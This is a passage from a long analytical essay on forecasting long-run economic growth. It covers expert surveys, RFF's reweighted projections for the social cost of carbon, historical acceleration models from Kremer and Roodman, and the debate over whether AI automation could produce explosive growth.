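For the eleven curves, the variance is 1.75 + 0.72, so the standard deviation is 1.57 points. The choice of method matters most for extreme outcomes. The chance that growth averages more than 5 percent a year until 2100 is 0.9 percent with averaged percentiles and 4.7 percent with averaged probabilities. Over half of the 4.7 percent comes from the one expert who expected growth of 4.3 percent. Both figures are rough because they depend on extending the curves well beyond the 90th percentile, the highest that the experts gave.

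### The results of the 2018 survey

In the published results, the experts' median forecast for world growth over 2010–2100 was 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus also made a statistical forecast from the slow movements in past growth. The middle half of the experts' distribution ran from 1.4 to 2.9 percent, one and a half times as wide as the statistical forecast's range of 1.7 to 2.7 percent.

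The experts' standard deviation implies a two-in-three chance of annual growth between about 1.0 and 3.2 percent. The 113-country model of Müller, Stock and Watson, which uses no expert opinion, gives a range of 1.1 to 3.0 percent over a hundred years at the same probability. This agreement is reassuring about the middle of the distribution, although the experts and the model drew on much the same history. Other statistical models give wider ranges.

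Nordhaus summed up the results by saying that "prospects are good, but uncertainties are much greater than people realize", according to ScienceBlog's *We may be underestimating future economic growth, and its potential climate effects*. A commentary in the journal that published the survey called it an important step forward and noted that energy forecasters and health-risk analysts had been slower than climate scientists to express uncertainty as probabilities.

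### Testing the experts

Averaging gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one, so Resources for the Future (RFF), a research organisation in Washington, tested its experts before combining their forecasts. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes how RFF interviewed ten economists by video for about two hours each in 2019 and 2020. The panel included Charles Jones and Lant Pritchett, as well as Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon, who have long disagreed about how much digital technology will raise growth.

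After four practice questions, the experts answered eleven test questions whose answers RFF already knew. For each, they gave a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile without looking anything up. The questions included China's average growth from 1980 to 2017, the average error of the Congressional Budget Office's five-year growth forecasts, and the time it takes to enforce a contract in low-income countries.

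If an expert's probabilities are accurate, about 5 percent of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45 percent between that and the median, 45 percent between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5 percent above. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly accurate expert would, by chance, depart from this pattern at least as much as the expert did. Scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.71. The highest corresponds to ten of the eleven true values falling between the expert's 5th and 95th percentiles, five below the median and five above.

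An expert could score well on accuracy by giving uselessly wide ranges, so a second score rewards narrow ones. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that experts with an accuracy score below 0.05 get no weight. One expert declined to take the test and three fell below the threshold, leaving six with weights between 3 and 30 percent. That is a good pass rate compared with earlier studies. Rennert and colleagues cite a review of 49 such studies in which about three quarters of the experts failed.

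Eleven questions are too few to rank the better experts reliably. RFF randomly redistributed the answers among the experts 1,000 times, and in about 64 percent of these shuffled panels, the best accuracy score was at least as high as the real panel's best score. The top expert's 30 percent weight may therefore be due in large part to luck. It is also unclear whether someone who can judge the uncertainty in past growth and business regulations can do the same for income in 2300. However, the weights made only a modest difference to the central forecast. Equal weights gave a somewhat higher median, and the gap almost disappeared by 2300.

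For the forecasts, the experts gave the 1st, 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles of income per person in the OECD countries in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They had data for 1915–2014 and a spreadsheet that converted growth rates into income levels, and this time they could consult other sources. Most of their median forecasts were below the average growth rate of the past hundred years. They named climate change most often as a cause of low growth, followed by world conflict, natural catastrophes and health crises. The most common answer for high growth was rapid technological progress, followed by regional cooperation and medical advances.

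### Reweighting 2,000 futures

Climate economists need forecasts for individual countries, but asking experts about each country's growth and how it relates to growth in other countries would take far too long. RFF instead used the survey to adjust 2,000 simulated futures from the model of Müller, Stock and Watson.

At first, each simulated future has a probability of 1 in 2,000. Suppose OECD growth exceeds a given rate in 100 of them, or 5 percent, but the target probability for such growth is 1 percent. The adjustment cuts the probability of each of those 100 futures to 1 in 10,000 and makes the others slightly more likely. RFF repeated this adjustment for different growth ranges and dates until the probabilities met all the targets at once.

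The targets combine the experts' distribution with the model's own. The experts' share rises in a straight line from zero in 2030 to 100 percent in 2200, reaching 41 percent in 2100, so the forecast for 2100 depends more on the statistical model than on the survey. Reweighting also cannot add outcomes missing from the 2,000 futures. If none of them contains a sudden jump in growth, the forecast gives such a jump zero probability, whatever the experts answer.

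RFF also limited the model's most extreme paths. Growth of 5 percent a year until 2300 would multiply income by more than 800,000 and bring the world average to over $10 billion per person. For horizons of up to 150 years, RFF found the fastest and slowest growth that any country had recorded over the same period. Over fifty years, the extremes were 7.0 percent a year in Equatorial Guinea and −2.4 percent in the Democratic Republic of Congo. RFF compared these records with the survey's extremes of 5.1 and −0.88 percent, applied whichever limit was looser, and reset any income beyond that limit to the limit. This changed less than 1 percent of the simulated values at each end.

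This is a sensible way to remove absurd results from a climate model, but it also rules out explosive growth by construction. An economy growing 30 percent a year would grow as much in thirteen years as one growing at Equatorial Guinea's record rate would in fifty. The lack of such growth in the final projections is therefore not independent evidence that it won't happen.

The experts' combined 1st and 99th percentiles for average OECD growth until 2300 were −0.6 and 4.4 percent a year. At all four dates, the experts' combined distribution was narrower than the model's and had a lower median. In the final projections, median world growth is slightly faster than in SSP3, a standard climate scenario in which international cooperation weakens and incomes grow slowly.

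### Carbon costs and pensions

RFF built these projections to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies used this figure for more than a decade to assess rules on vehicles and power plants, and the government's interim value in 2021 was $51 a ton. That estimate gave equal weight to five economic scenarios, although their creators had given them no probabilities.

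The table shows how growth affects the value of future climate damage. It starts from US income per person in 2025, about $69,750 in 2017 dollars, and assumes climate change costs 2 percent of income in 2100. The last two columns convert that loss to today's value, because economists usually count a future dollar as worth less than a present one.

| Growth (percent a year) | Income per person in 2100 | Climate loss per person in 2100 | Value today at a fixed 3 percent discount rate | Value today at a discount rate linked to growth |
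|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $147,000 | $2,900 | $320 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $308,000 | $6,200 | $670 | $840 |
| 3 | $640,000 | $12,800 | $1,400 | $700 |

The last column uses a formula known as the Ramsey rule:

discount rate = ρ + η × growth rate

ρ is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. The table assumes a ρ of 0.2 percent and an η of 1.25. With these values, faster growth makes the loss larger, but it also makes the people who bear it richer, and the second effect is stronger.

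With a fixed discount rate, the average of the three values is about $800, almost a fifth more than the value at 2 percent growth, so a government that used only the central growth forecast would underestimate the expected damage. With the linked rate, the average is almost the same as the value at 2 percent, but slow growth matters more than fast growth. Rennert and colleagues likewise find that low-growth futures contribute substantially to the social cost of carbon.

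Some of these low-growth futures may count climate damage twice. RFF asked the experts to leave out the effects of further climate change, because its model subtracts them later. Only two of the ten provided adjusted forecasts, and several said they couldn't separate climate change from the other risks.

Growth can also affect warming. Christensen reports that in Nordhaus's DICE model, raising productivity growth by two standard deviations increases carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 by 163 percent and the social cost of carbon by more than 70 percent. Using the 2018 growth forecasts, he and his co-authors estimated a 35 percent chance that carbon dioxide concentrations would exceed those in the most severe standard scenario. But according to ScienceBlog, Christensen linked high growth to high emissions "in the absence of meaningful climate policy".

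RFF's separate survey of ten emissions experts makes the 35 percent figure doubtful, even if the growth forecasts behind it are sound. Several of the experts expected fast growth to raise emissions until at least 2050 but then, most likely, to bring rapid and complete decarbonisation. In the projections based on the survey, the chance of emissions as high as those in the most severe scenario stays below 1 percent until the middle of the next century.

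Slow growth is bad for US Social Security because pensions already being paid rise with prices, not wages. Suppose new pensions are a fixed share of current wages, people collect them for twenty years, the same number retire each year, and the system costs 14 percent of wages when real wages grow 2 percent a year. It would eventually cost 15.4 percent with 1 percent growth and 12.8 percent with 3 percent growth.

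### What the experts add

The median forecast from the 2018 survey mostly repeats past growth. In Maddison's figures, which the Modeling Uncertainty Project summarised, world income per person grew 1.6, 1.5, 3.3 and 2.5 percent a year in the four quarters of the twentieth century, an average of 2.2 percent. The experts, who had charts of that century in front of them, gave a median forecast of 2.1 percent.

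The experts' uncertainty is much larger than those figures alone would suggest. If growth in each quarter-century were independent and varied as much as it did in the twentieth century, ninety-year averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, compared with the experts' 1.1. Four observations are a weak basis for comparison, but the experts evidently did not expect growth in the twenty-first century simply to vary as it did in the twentieth.

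RFF's experts forecast slower growth than the trend. Some also considered events absent from the growth record, which led to some of the widest ranges. One expert allowed for global events that would end civilisation. RFF excluded that expert's answers from the final results because such events were outside the survey's scope, did not fit the assumptions of federal policy analysis and distorted the combined distribution. The exclusion makes sense for setting fuel-economy rules, but the resulting probabilities apply only if civilisation survives. Roger Cooke, who developed RFF's scoring method, had complained in Cooke (2012) that economists almost universally assume growth will go on forever and overlook the possibility of collapse.

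The surveys are less informative about how fast technology might make the economy grow. RFF's experts named technology as the main cause of high growth, but RFF did not ask them for separate forecasts with and without a particular breakthrough. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT's release in 2022, while newer surveys such as *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* include questions specifically about AI.

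Shorter forecasts give some idea of how reliable experts are. Morikawa (2020), in *Most Long-Term Growth Forecasts by Economics Researchers Biased Upwards*, checked ten-year growth forecasts for Japan that academic and private-sector economists had made in 2006 and 2007, and found that most were too high. The financial crisis struck soon afterwards, so many of the errors may have had the same cause.

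The century-long forecasts will take much longer to check. Even if world growth had averaged only 1 percent a year between 2010 and 2025, growth of 2.3 percent a year from then on would bring the average for 2010–2100 to the experts' median forecast of 2.1 percent.

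## Which stretch of history should set expectations for AI

Neither the statistical models nor the expert surveys give a usable probability of explosive growth, because nothing like it has happened since 1900. Another approach is to look at how often growth has changed pace in the past. That frequency depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how likely a future event is.

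The case against explosive growth is strongest when the reference class is American growth since 1870. Since then, electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer have each spread through most of the economy. All three took over human work, and computers took over mental work as well, yet income per person still grew about 2 percent a year on average. A lasting jump of even five percentage points would have been obvious within about six years, so none has gone unnoticed. To expect explosive growth from AI is to predict an effect that none of these technologies had.

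### Counting years and technologies

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns such a record into a probability. It assumes that a break in the trend has the same chance of occurring every year, and that nobody knows this chance. Before looking at the record, the rule treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A long run without a break then makes the high values implausible. Averaging over all values, weighted by how well they fit the record, gives

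chance of a break in the next m years = m / (n + m + 1)

where n is the number of years without a break so far. From 1870 to 2026 n is 156, so the chance of a break by 2050 is 24/181, or about 13 percent. By 2100 it is 32 percent. The same formula works for technologies. After three without an acceleration, the chance that the fourth brings one is 1/5, or 20 percent.

These probabilities are low, but not low enough to rule anything out. They also depend on choices that the record does not settle.

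| What the forecaster counts | Chance of a break |
|---|---|
| 156 years since 1870, none with a break | 13 percent by 2050 |
| 97 years since 1929, none with a break | 20 percent by 2050 |
| 156 years, with more initial weight on chances near 0 and 1 | 7 percent by 2050 |
| Electricity, engine and computer | 20 percent for AI |
| The same, with computing split into mainframe, personal computer and internet | 14 percent for AI |
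| Steam, electricity and computing, with steam counted as an acceleration | 40 percent for AI |

The last row is defensible, since British growth did speed up while steam spread, although steam explains only part of the increase.

The rule also doesn't account for the size of a break. A fall in growth from 2 to 1 percent would count, as would a rise to 3 percent. If half of all breaks are slowdowns and one acceleration in ten takes growth above 30 percent, a 13 percent chance of a break implies about a 0.7 percent chance of explosive growth. But the one-in-ten figure is invented, and we can't estimate a better one from the record because it contains no such acceleration.

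The count of years also uses no information about AI, so it would give the same 13 percent if computers did not exist.

### Thousands of years of acceleration

A longer record suggests instead that growth could accelerate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, notes that growth of world output first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, so a naive extrapolation puts 30 percent growth only decades away. Taken literally, that extrapolation has already failed, because a third increase shortened in the same proportion would have taken about 40 years and brought growth to 30 percent in the 1940s.

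Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offers a simple explanation for the acceleration. Any number of people can use an idea once someone has had it, and a larger population contains more people who might have one. If everyone is equally likely to invent something, technology A improves at a rate proportional to the population P:

growth rate of A = g × P

Here g measures how inventive each person is. Kremer adds an assumption from Thomas Malthus, that population grows whenever income per person is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Land is fixed, so output is A × P^α, with α below 1, and each extra person adds less than the one before. Better technology therefore feeds more people until income per person is back where it started. If α is two thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people. Combining the two assumptions gives

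growth rate of P = g × P / (1 − α)

According to the theory, a population twice as large should grow twice as fast. The table tests this with Kremer's data. If the theory held exactly, the last column would be constant.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth until the next estimate (percent a year) | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 1.1 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.33 |
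| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 0.41 |

Over these years the last column varies by a factor of about three, while population rises more than a thousandfold. That is a good fit for such a crude theory, at least until 1960.

Kremer also compared five regions that lost contact about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population. The probability of an exact match by chance is 1 in 120. But population may not be the cause. Davidson points out that Eurasia also seems to have started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia.

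### Why the equation reaches infinity

A more general form of Kremer's result is

growth rate of y = s × y^B

where y is the size of the population or the economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is 0, growth is constant. If B is 1, as in Kremer's simple model, each doubling takes half as long as the last. Suppose the first takes 100 years. The next ones take 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. The same happens more slowly for any B above 0, and the time left is

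1 / (B × current growth rate)

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead fell from 2 percent a year in the 1960s to about 1 percent by 2020.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted the equation to world output since 10,000 BC. He added random shocks to allow for other paths the economy might have taken, so the model gives a range of dates for the explosion. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The median date for infinite output is 2047, and the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

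Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, because energy and materials are finite. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could collapse as well as take off. When he let production use up natural resources in a simulated economy, output crashed instead of exploding.

He also argues that economists should be puzzled by steady growth rather than by acceleration. If population, capital and technology all grow when output grows, standard theory predicts acceleration. It predicts steady growth only if the modeller assumes that some input grows at a fixed rate regardless of output.

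But the long record measures total output, while the two percent trend is in income per person. Before 1500, nearly all growth in output was growth in population. When Roodman fitted his equation to world income per person, or to French income per person as a stand-in for the frontier, the typical simulated history exploded before 6600 BC. Neither series supports a forecast of explosive growth the way total output does.

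### What ended the acceleration

Kremer's feedback loop works only if extra output leads to more people. That stopped happening in the richest countries around 1880, when birth rates began to fall even as incomes rose. The rest of the world followed later. In figures Roodman cites, births per woman worldwide fell from 5.0 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. As birth rates fell, new ideas mostly raised income per person rather than population.

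In Kremer's fuller model, income per person gradually rises if population takes time to respond to better technology. Once people are rich enough to want fewer children, population growth slows and the acceleration ends.

This explanation fits both stretches of history. In semi-endogenous theory, where ideas get harder to find, steady growth in the number of researchers produces steady growth in income. If extra output also produces extra researchers, growth can accelerate. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* therefore finds constant growth since 1880 consistent with faster growth in future, if something restores the link from output to "people".

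The timing fits too. Income per person at the frontier stopped accelerating around 1900, soon after birth rates there began to fall. World population growth peaked only in the 1960s, and growth in world output stopped accelerating at about the same time.

A rival explanation is that ideas became so hard to find in the twentieth century that no feedback could have kept growth accelerating. Kremer's algebra suggests that this would require a very steep decline in research productivity. Even if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, as in Philippon's additive model, population growth still rises roughly in proportion to P^(2/3), where P is population. Davidson likewise finds that in several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had still responded to output, despite the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues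 measured. These results come from models and do not test what actually happened. Davidson is about 75 percent confident that population growth is the ultimate source of the recent steady trend.

### Early data and sudden jumps

Estimates of ancient output are very rough. Roodman sets income per person at a subsistence level of $400 a year for 10,000 BC and earlier, and takes population from historians who often copied or adjusted one another's figures. But errors in these numbers barely change his forecast. Moving every estimate to the bottom of its range of uncertainty, a factor of almost three for the oldest, changes the median date from 2047 to 2050, and moving every estimate to the top changes it to 2043.

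Bad data cannot account for the whole acceleration. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones cites an argument by Lant Pritchett that does not depend on early data. Extending 2 percent growth backwards from an American income per person of $3,000 in 1870 gives $57 a year in 1670. Nobody could have survived on that, so growth must once have been far slower.

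It is much harder to tell from the data whether growth rose smoothly or in a few jumps. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates increased roughly in line with the size of the economy, which suggests a smooth rise. But when Kremer's own population figures are averaged over longer periods, they show growth of about 0.01 percent a year from 10,000 to 4000 BC, 0.08 percent from then until AD 1, 0.06 percent until 1500 and 0.34 percent until 1900. Between 4000 BC and 1500, population rose sixtyfold but its growth rate did not rise. That looks like one jump after the invention of farming and another around the industrial revolution.

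In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel tests whether growth accelerated smoothly and, according to Davidson, suggests a single slow step up between about 1500 and 1900 instead. A commenter on the post objects that Garfinkel sometimes tests whether growth rose exactly in proportion to size (B = 1), when any B above 0 still leads to infinity. The objection is mathematically correct but doesn't address the evidence for jumps. Roodman's model also has trouble with that evidence, because growth during the first century of the industrial revolution was well above what the model would have forecast from earlier data. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which is sympathetic to the idea of acceleration, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

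Past jumps in growth do not rule out another, but they make its date much harder to forecast. Counting them helps little, because the estimate from Laplace's rule depends on whether history is measured in years or in doublings of world output. Two jumps in about 12,000 years imply a 0.6 percent chance of another by 2050. Output has doubled about sixteen times over the same period and, at today's growth rate, will double once more by 2050. Counting by doublings therefore implies a 17 percent chance, almost thirty times as high. Counting doublings makes sense if growth itself brings the next jump closer, and counting years if jumps arrive regardless of growth.

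### The failure since 1960

The strongest evidence against extrapolating the acceleration in growth comes from recent, well-measured data. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) plots how long the world economy took to double at each point in history. The doubling times fell along a nearly straight line until around 1960. Had that trend continued, they would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century.

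Davidson thinks the conflict with Roodman's model is only moderate. World output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 fell between the 20th and 30th percentiles of what the model would have forecast from earlier data. Four results that low in a row would have less than a 1 percent chance if independent, but slow decades tend to follow one another, so the true chance is higher. The model fits the frontier worse, with every observation of French income per person after 1870 below its median.

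The forecast date also depends on the data used. Extending the data from 2000 to 2019 delays Roodman's median date for infinite output by sixteen years, from 2031 to 2047. With an alternative set of historical estimates that stops in 2000, the median date was 2022.

One reason is that the model's growth rate for 2020 was about 7 percent, but actual growth had been little more than 3 percent. With a B of 0.55, the formula above gives 26 years until infinity at 7 percent growth and 61 years at 3 percent, which moves the date to about 2080. Davidson built a version that starts from actual recent growth. Its median year for growth to reach 30 percent is 2082, with an 80 percent interval from 2035 to 2870, which is wide enough to fit almost any view of this century.

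The starting date of the data also matters. When Davidson refitted Roodman's model to shorter records, the probability of explosive growth by 2100 was above 50% only if the data began in 1300 or earlier.

### Davidson's estimate and Benjamin Jones's reply

Davidson relies more on the steady trend for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and increasingly on the long acceleration for later decades. He thinks someone who trusts no theory of growth should adopt what he calls the ignorance story: growth has risen greatly before for reasons nobody fully understands, so 120 steady years can't rule out another rise.

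He also questions how much the 2018 expert survey counts against explosive growth, because the economists received no information about the earlier acceleration or AI and rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average.

He bases his own probability on an argument about causes. He puts the chance that AI able to replace human workers arrives in time for explosive growth by 2100 at more than 30 percent, and the chance that growth then explodes at more than a third. Multiplying them gives more than 10 percent. An appendix to the report puts his overall estimate at about 30 percent.

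Benjamin Jones, an economist who has written about AI and growth with Charles Jones, accepts that growth accelerated in the past but considers 30 percent growth "very unlikely". He objects to Davidson's use of ratios because they depend on the starting rate. A rise from 0.3 to 3 percent is tenfold, a rise from 0.03 to 3 percent is a hundredfold, and a rise from zero is infinite, so history doesn't establish any particular multiple. He thinks history does reliably show that growth can increase by about three percentage points, far less than the nearly thirty needed to reach 30 percent.

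Davidson replies that this reasoning would have failed in 1600. An economist then could have ruled out 3 percent growth because growth had never risen by more than 0.3 percentage points. He concedes that the ratio depends on which ancient growth rate one picks, and suggests using only rates that lasted for several doublings of output. Jones is right that the tenfold steps are not a law, but his own measure has the same weakness, since the largest past increase in growth was always unprecedented when it happened.

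Jones also objects that at 30 percent a year, income would rise about 700-fold in 25 years, while American income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to survive. He adds that firms would have to replace most of their equipment every few years, and that workers and owners whose skills and assets lost their value would try to block the change. Scientists would still have to wait for experiments, and he expects tasks that machines do badly to hold back the rest of the economy. Davidson answers that ten years of such growth would bring roughly as much progress as the last century did. Jones agrees that a limited burst, perhaps a decade long, is more plausible than sustained growth.

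### Where the trend counts as evidence

The two economists disagree much less about the past than about why growth was steady. Suppose growth has been steady since 1880 because extra output no longer produced extra workers and researchers. Electricity, engines and computers did not change that, because each still needed people to run it and to invent what came next. A forecaster who expects growth to explode once machines can replace people would then have predicted the same steady growth over the past 156 years as one who expects it never to explode. The trend is therefore not evidence for either forecast over the other. It is evidence only about how soon machines will replace people, since 156 years of automation have not yet replaced them.

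The bottlenecks Benjamin Jones describes would make the 2 percent trend more relevant to AI. If growth stayed at 2 percent because some tasks always lagged behind, because experiments take time or because people resist disruption, those forces have already limited how much three major technologies raised growth, and they could limit AI in the same way. Explosive growth would then require AI to remove limits that remained after electricity and computing.

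## How AI could end steady growth

An economy can use its savings to build more machines but not to add workers. In Solow's model, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 26 percent, so extra saving cannot raise growth for long.

AI that could do all human work would remove this limit, because savings could then buy workers too, in the form of computers and robots. Twice as many machines would produce twice as much:

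Y = A × K

K is now the value of all machines, including the ones that replace people, and A is the yearly output per dollar of machines. If the economy saves a share s of its output and a share δ of its machines wears out each year, then

growth rate of K = s × A − δ

Unlike in Solow's model, a one-off improvement in technology now permanently raises the growth rate. With a saving rate of 20 percent and depreciation of 10 percent, raising A from 1 to 1.1 lifts growth from 10 to 12 percent a year.

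This equation failed Jones's 1995 test, but the countries he studied still needed people to run the machines, so the failure is not evidence against using it here.

### The price of a machine worker

How fast such an economy would grow depends mostly on what a machine worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, assume that technology stands still and that labour, human or machine, earns 70 percent of income. Output then grows more than 30 percent a year if

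cost of a machine worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

They take an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and put the cost of equivalent computer hardware at about $15,000. At that price, a saving rate of 20 percent is enough, which is in line with past saving rates in Western countries.

Their formula implies that a dollar of machines would produce about $1.50 a year, compared with about 33 cents per dollar of capital in the United States today. The table starts from that figure, with 20 percent saving, 10 percent depreciation and a constant human population. In both economies technology improves by 1 percent a year.

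| Years from start | Growth with human workers (percent a year) | Output with human workers (start = 1) | Growth with machine workers (percent a year) | Output with machine workers (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 21 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 24 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 28 | 77 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 32 | about 1,000 |

The same slow progress keeps growth constant in the first economy but makes it accelerate in the second, where growth passes 30 percent after 26 years.

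These results are very sensitive to the assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu ignore depreciation in their main calculation, although their hardware price assumes that a chip lasts three years. With 30 percent depreciation, machines in the example would wear out as fast as the economy replaced them, and output would at first grow only 1 percent a year. They reply that a saving rate of 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached, would restore explosive growth. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, a machine worker costs ten times as much, and growth drops to about 6 percent even before depreciation. They expect cheaper hardware to help. Computing prices have halved roughly every 2.5 years, and at that rate a tenfold gap would close in about eight years. But they leave out the cost of robots and assume that software will use its hardware as efficiently as the brain does.

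Another problem is finding buyers for all this output. Unlike population growth, AI would add workers without adding consumers, so the same people would have to consume far more. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this would make explosive growth considerably harder if AI did little for research. They answer that raising everyone to the living standard of their country's richest residents would multiply GDP many times over without any new technology.

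People might also insist on human teachers, therapists or athletes. Suppose such services make up a quarter of everything they consume, and other goods are a poor substitute (an elasticity of substitution of one third). Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output could still rise eightfold, which would take about eight years at 30 percent growth a year. If automation happened quickly, such a limit on demand would cut explosive growth short rather than prevent it.

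Land and energy could be tighter limits. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about 1,000 times as much energy from sunlight as humans use, and note that buildings and roads cover 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If land use rose in step with output, the land would run out at about 67 times today's output. The economy with machine workers in the table reaches that limit in its twentieth year, before its growth has reached 30 percent. An economy growing 30 percent a year from the start would reach it after sixteen years. So land doesn't rule out explosive growth, but it could rule out the slower paths to it, unless output per square kilometre rose.

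Factories and power stations also take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached about 15, so explosive growth would require only doubling that peak rate, with help from AI. But China had richer countries to copy, which weakens this reply.

### Machines that do research

In the example above, technology improved at a fixed 1 percent a year. If machines also did the research, higher output would buy more researchers, whose ideas would raise output again. Even if ideas get harder to find, as in semi-endogenous theory, Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates if

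β + λ/(1−φ) > 1

The first term, β, measures how strongly output responds to the number of machines, and is 1 if doubling the machines doubles output. The second, built from the exponents λ and φ of the semi-endogenous equation, measures how much technology, A, eventually improves when research increases. The value used for it, 0.32, comes from Bloom and colleagues and means that doubling research eventually raises A by about 25 percent. The second term is included in the sum only if machines do the research, because output cannot buy an unlimited number of human researchers.

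| Work that machines do | β | Research term | Sum | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither production nor research | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | Depends on population and outside progress |
| All research | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.65 | A burst that fades |
| All production | 1 | 0 | 1 | Constant at s × A − δ |
| All production and research | 1 | 0.32 | 1.32 | Accelerating |

Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in their review of the theory that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, while automating research alone might not. Many discussions of AI and growth instead emphasize automating research.

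If everything were automated, doubling the number of machines would eventually multiply output by 2.5. If we ignore depreciation and duplicated research, each doubling of output would raise the growth rate by about 18 percent. An economy growing 20 percent a year would be growing 30 percent a year after about seven years, and in theory its output would become infinite after about 21 years.

Growth accelerates as long as β is above 0.68, and Erdil and Besiroglu think the available evidence on production puts it well above that. But that evidence comes from economies that were not short of land or energy, and β would fall if either became scarce.

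Physical experiments are harder to fit into this condition, because adding researchers doesn't shorten a drug trial or a crop test. Extra output can pay for more trials at once, so the wait slows the feedback without necessarily stopping it. Similarly, Erdil and Besiroglu find that a lag of a few years between investment and results only slightly lowers the growth they predict. But running trials in parallel doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the last, and in such fields doubling research would raise A by less than the 0.32 implies.

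### Nine objections and their odds

Erdil and Besiroglu give a rough probability that each of nine objections would prevent explosive growth, using a fixed scale of verbal ratings. The table converts the ratings into percentages.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth (percent) |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33 |
| Inputs that cannot grow, such as land and energy | 10–33 |
| Slow automation | 10–33 |
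| AI too unreliable or unsafe to deploy widely | 10–33 |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33 |
| Research harder than expected | 1–10 |
| Preference for human-made goods and services | 1–10 |
| Earlier technologies did not accelerate growth | 1–10 |
| Fundamental physical limits | 1–10 |

Erdil and Besiroglu judge explosive growth this century about as likely as not (33 to 66 percent) if AI comes to do nearly all human work, and consider anything below 20 percent unreasonably low. The odds for the individual objections don't obviously support this. If the first five objections each had a 20 percent chance of succeeding, the other four each had a 5 percent chance, and all were independent, the chance that none succeeds would be 27 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are not independent. For instance, if AI turns out to be extremely good at solving problems, it will find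 ways around bottlenecks and governments will be less willing to restrict it. That is plausible, but their overall figure then depends on a judgement about how strongly the objections are correlated.

The eighth objection is the two percent trend itself. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this objection for most technologies and would not expect even cheap fusion power to cause explosive growth. They make an exception for AI that can replace workers, because labour is the only major input that an economy can't expand by investing more.

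They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, more than the tight rules on nuclear power, because the economic and military rewards of AI are so large. They also cite Britain, which from the 1780s tried to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers evaded the bans, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s. This example is weak evidence about governments that restrict AI at home, because Britain was trying to keep its technology from foreigners, not to stop its own factories from using it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from The Economist showing that local opposition already stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

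Slow automation would lower annual growth by spreading the gains over more years. If full automation multiplied output 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average 12 percent a year. If the same increase took 40 years, growth would average 26 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition could take at most about 30 to 40 years.

### Scenarios for the transition

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model different speeds of automation in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank human tasks by complexity and let machines take over ever more complex ones. If there is no limit to how complex tasks can get, people may always have work left to do, and wages can keep rising. If there is a limit, machines can eventually do every task, after twenty years in one scenario and five in another. Output can then grow as fast as the economy can build machines, while wages collapse to the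 cost of having a machine do the work. Wages may start falling earlier if automation outpaces investment.

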